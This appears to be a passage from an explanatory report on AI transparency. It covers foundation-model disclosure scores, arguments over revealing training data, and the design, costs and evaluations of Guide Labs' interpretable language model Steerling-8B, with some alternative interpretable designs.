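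### Is disclosure getting worse?

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored large AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency, on subjects from training data to a model's economic impact. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to 40 in 2025. Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. In 2023, as The AI Downside notes, none of the ten companies then in the index scored a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data.

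Some companies' scores fell even further. Meta's went from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. But these comparisons overstate the decline to an unknown extent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. Adding companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, also changed the average.

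The 2025 edition also came out before most of the EU summaries. The next edition should show whether a legal duty has improved disclosure, although a developer that fills in the form vaguely may gain few points.

### The arguments for secrecy

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't defend their interests if they don't know what data a company used. Copyright is the clearest case, because an author has little basis for a claim without evidence that her work was in the data. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in a brief supporting California's law that AI companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens (described in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Commission says that researchers need the information to study a model's limits, and that businesses can use it to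 check how diverse the data are before they build on the model.

Developers reply that choosing and preparing data is a large part of what makes one model better than another. This is a good reason to keep the exact mix and filtering methods secret, as the EU form allows. It is a weaker reason to withhold the names of large websites, because a competitor could guess many of them and still not know how much text to take from each.

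Privacy and security are also stronger reasons to withhold the data themselves than to withhold a summary. A full copy could expose personal information again. An exact schedule of a crawler's page visits could help someone plant false or harmful text in the next model's training data. Neither danger seems serious if a developer only names the datasets and domains it has already used.

Fear of lawsuits may explain more of the silence. Orr writes that copyright cases have given developers an incentive to hide what they used. A developer that lists a website may give the site's owner evidence for a claim, which is a real risk for the company. But helping rightsholders enforce their rights is one of the EU rule's stated purposes. The good summaries from small developers show that the form is workable, though a company that used only licensed data, as Bria reports it did, has less to fear from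 filling it in.

Orr thinks more detailed lists would not be enough, because they don't show why developers chose the data. Crawlers, for example, can favour older, well-linked English-language sites, and outsiders don't know how the large companies' crawlers choose pages. Anyone who wants to challenge those choices needs to know the reasons for them. For an author who only wants to know whether a company used her book, a detailed list is more useful.

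### What a list of sources can and cannot explain

Even a complete list of training data would not explain a single decision, because the list is the same for every user and every question. It can't show which of several billion documents influenced one answer from a chatbot, or how a model used one applicant's details, which is what CK wanted to know after she was refused a phone contract.

A list of training data sources can point to faults that affect many answers at once, such as the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors, which researchers could have suspected from the sources of the X-rays alone. It also lets website owners block a named crawler before the next model is trained, and gives researchers a starting point for testing whether a missing language or region leads to worse results.

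For instance, a Polish law firm can learn from the summary for Bielik, an open Polish model, that its developers used Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. But Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model, and the EU form requires its developers to report only the data they added. The firm depends on Mistral's disclosures for information about the original model's training data.

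## A language model built to show its reasons and sources

The methods for tracing Claude's activations and OLMo's sources are applied to models that have already been trained. The company Guide Labs instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to be traceable from the start. It released the model, which has about 8 billion weights, in February 2026. In August, Steerling-8B was the largest publicly available language model built to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

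Guide Labs says in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users can trace any group of words the model writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the design and argue that it reduces performance only slightly. If they are right, Rudin's advice to build readable models could extend to language models.

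### Concepts between the input and the answer

The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network that reads chest X-rays might first score each image for named findings, such as "cloudy patches" or "enlarged heart", and then predict a disease from a weighted sum of those scores. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported an enlarged heart can correct that score and get a new prediction. She can see how the scores lead to the prediction, but not how the network got the scores from the pixels.

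Text needs many more concepts than X-rays do, and the model needs labelled examples to learn them. Guide Labs found no suitable collection, so it made one in three steps:

1. The team cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, an open language model, wrote about 10 to 15 tags for each, which produced 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. Mistral Small then named the groups. With some added labels for tone, demographic references and safety topics, the list had 33,732 concepts.
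3. The team trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 billion passages.

The labels became less accurate between the second step and the third, which produced the labels Steerling learned from. Mistral Small also rated how well concepts fitted their passages, on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means "very strongly present". The average rating fell from 3.50 after the second step to 2.94 after the third.

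### An exact sum for every word

During training, a program replaced some tokens with a mask, a marker for missing text, and Steerling learned to predict the originals. To write, Steerling starts with a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about. When the block is full, it starts another.

For each position, a transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. In an ordinary model, the final layer turns h directly into a score for every possible next token. Steerling has a concept layer in between, which splits h into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model developed during training, and a remainder. The score of a candidate token y is

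score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the activity of named concept i, from 0 to 1. Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and W_y is the list for the token. The product Kᵢ · W_y measures how strongly the concept favours that token. The second sum covers the unnamed concepts in the same way, and ε is whatever the concepts don't explain.

The model is trained simultaneously to predict the hidden tokens, activate the named concepts that the labels list for a passage, use the unnamed concepts to account for the rest of h, and avoid storing the same information in both kinds of concept. Training also switches off the remainder at random so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

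### Tracing and changing one output

In Guide Labs' online demonstration, a reader can click on a passage and see which concepts contributed to it, including tones such as "clinical" and topics such as "Genetic alteration methodologies". As an invented example using these two concepts, suppose the model has to complete the sentence "Doctors treated the disease by editing the patient's …".

| Part of the score | "genes" | "cells" |
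|---|---|---|
| Genetic alteration methodologies | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| Clinical tone | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Other named concepts | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Remainder | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **7.0** |

The model writes "genes", mostly because of the concept in the first row. If a developer deletes only that row, "genes" falls to 5.0 and "cells" to 6.5, so the model writes "cells" instead.

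To find out which words of the prompt mattered, the developer can compare each word with a mask. The model has learned to treat a mask as missing information, whereas most language models were never trained on blanks. The word "editing" would probably matter most here. Steerling makes the comparison with Integrated Gradients, which had mixed results in the tests of heat maps. Integrated Gradients also uses blends of mask and word, which were not part of the model's training, so simply replacing the word with a mask would be a cleaner test.

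To find related training data, the software averages the model's internal numbers over a passage and converts them into the format of a search index. It then retrieves the most similar of the 11 billion training passages. It might find an article on gene therapy that OLMoTrace would miss because the article shares no phrase with the output.

But training text that resembles the model's output did not necessarily influence it. The release announcement said that the training data "drove the output", whereas Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim influence. They tested the index by searching for 1,000 passages already in it, and for 96.8% of them the passage itself appeared in the top ten results. This shows that the index can find a known passage, but not that the model learned anything from it.

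Guide Labs suggests using these tools together to repair a model. In its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company starts with a harmful output, instructions for explosive devices. It identifies the concepts and training documents behind the output, then suppresses the concepts without retraining the model.

Suppressing a concept is harder than deleting a row in a table. When the researchers subtracted a concept about academic publishing, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering them. The researchers now reduce only the scores that the concept raises. They also change the model's internal numbers in earlier layers, and the full effect of that change can't be predicted from the table.

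### What it costs

The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same number of concepts, it would account for 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and less than 1% of the largest models. Guide Labs hopes to expand the list to millions of concepts, which would raise the share.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without it, both in Steerling's style and in the usual left-to-right style. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how prediction error falls with more computing power. They also find that larger training runs made the concepts more accurate and easier to recognise.

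The researchers describe these runs as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the controlled comparison range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only about 50. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. However, this prediction concerns only models with the concept layer, so it doesn't show how much better an equally large model without the layer would have been.

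The trends are even less reliable for the largest models. Taken literally, they imply that left-to-right models with the concept layer would eventually have lower error than those without it (1.19 against 1.86), but the uncertainty is large. The researchers think the smallest models did unusually badly because the concept list took up so much of their capacity, making the later improvement look steeper.

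Steerling's benchmark results give a more direct but less controlled comparison. Each column below shows average scores on a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Base version | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
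| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11% below the average of its six rivals, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues consider this competitive. But the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what most people use, scores 26% below its rivals' average. The rivals are also old, with none newer than early 2025.

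The concept layer may not be the main reason for the gap. The researchers found that they had hidden too many tokens late in training and included too little mathematics and code. After they corrected both problems in a shorter second run, the average on seven benchmarks rose by about 10 percentage points. The results show that a model of this size can have a readable layer and still reach moderate performance. The layer's exact effect on performance remains unknown, and a test at the scale of the leading models would be far more expensive.

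### How much of the output has a name?

Steerling has 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. For each token, it uses up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. Guide Labs reported at release that over 84% of each token's score came from the concept layer. In the technical report, the figure is 87.6% for the base version and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. These percentages count named and unnamed concepts together, so they don't show how much of the score comes from concepts a person can read.

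They can also exaggerate the role of concepts, because the calculation ignores plus and minus signs. Suppose the named concepts add 6 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The calculation attributes 11 of 12 points, or 92%, to the concept layer, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

The exact sum is weaker evidence than it sounds. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for, so the parts would add up to the right score even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rely so heavily on the remainder that the sum would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

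Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The researchers kept it because a smaller model they trained without a remainder was about 31% accurate at choosing sensible endings for short texts, compared with 36% for a model that had one.

Even the named concepts are mostly topics, which often don't explain why the model gave a particular answer. If Steerling added 36 and 59, an active concept for arithmetic would favour numbers in general but wouldn't show how the model arrived at 95. The transformer does that calculation, and it is as hard to follow as any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their guarantee as "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

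### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people find the concepts coherent. They showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with one of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, the participants found a recognisable concept. They judged the concept borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. Mistral Small therefore names word lists well, at least when the lists make sense.

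But both rounds tested the labels in the training data. To test the trained model, the researchers took the words each concept favours most and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the words are off-topic and 4 means there is only minor noise. Mistral Small had also chosen the names, so a separate judge would have been better.

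A concept may also encode information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution in the table would be correct, but a reader would not know that gender had affected the output.

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning was similarly misleading. Steerling's design partly addresses the post's concern because the concepts contribute directly to the score. The model could still keep important information in the unnamed concepts or the remainder, so the best test is to change a named concept and observe the result.

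### Tests of changing concepts

Madsen and colleagues ran such a test with 72 random concepts. They either asked for a concept in the prompt or strengthened it inside the model. They then used Mistral Small to score the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality.

| Method | Concept present | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
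| Strengthening the concept | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Strengthening it after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers attributed this to the absence of such changes in training, so they included them in the second run. The final model expresses the chosen concept more strongly than the earlier model did when prompted to, but its text is worse. Giving each concept an exact place in the sum was therefore not enough to make the model easy to control.

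An outside test, reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. The researchers gave Steerling 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention or posed another hazard, and it recognised 51 of the 144. They then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. On the cases written by a physician, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so choosing the relevant concepts gave no clear advantage.

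Basu and colleagues suggest that the named concepts hardly affect the output, because 99.92% of concept activations were close to zero. That inference seems weak because the other 0.08% is about 27 of the 33,732 concepts, as expected from a model designed to use up to 32 at a time.

Steerling was also a poor candidate for correction because it barely distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones, flagging 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. Basu and colleagues scored its answers by keyword search, which may have missed some correct ones. They also replaced the activity of concepts in the concept layer, whereas Madsen and colleagues act on earlier layers. The test therefore doesn't show that editing concepts never works, but a hospital would have no reason to rely on such editing for triage.

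Readability was not the only obstacle. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, by changing its activations. Their best method fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. This was better than Steerling's result, but it left about three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected.

### Other ways to build a readable language model

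Several research groups have tried other designs, mostly at a smaller scale. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 model that forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The link to the training data is part of the prediction, whereas Steerling has to search for similar text afterwards. Concept bottleneck language models from 2025 use much shorter lists of concepts, such as world news, sport, business and technology for sorting news articles.

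*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. The model and its user must agree on what each concept means, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the way they combine must be simple enough for the user to follow. Steerling does not meet the second condition, because its unnamed parts can change the output while all the named concepts stay the same. The paper reports that language models built on its principles performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design. This supports Guide Labs' argument, although the two groups are not entirely separate, since Barbiero commented on a draft of the Steerling report.

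*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes taking the decision away from the language model. For a claim for state benefits, experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts such as income, residency and employment status, with probabilities that show how each depends on the others. A language model would read the application and fill in the facts, the network would calculate whether the person qualifies, and a language model would put the result into words. A rejected applicant could then dispute a specific fact or link in the diagram, which is more useful to her than a list of topics.

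This is still a proposal, and Leonelli considers the step from text to facts its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads an applicant's income, the network may detect a conflict with other facts and have the language model reread the text. But the network would not detect a mistake that fits the rest of the application, and the applicant would have to find it herself.
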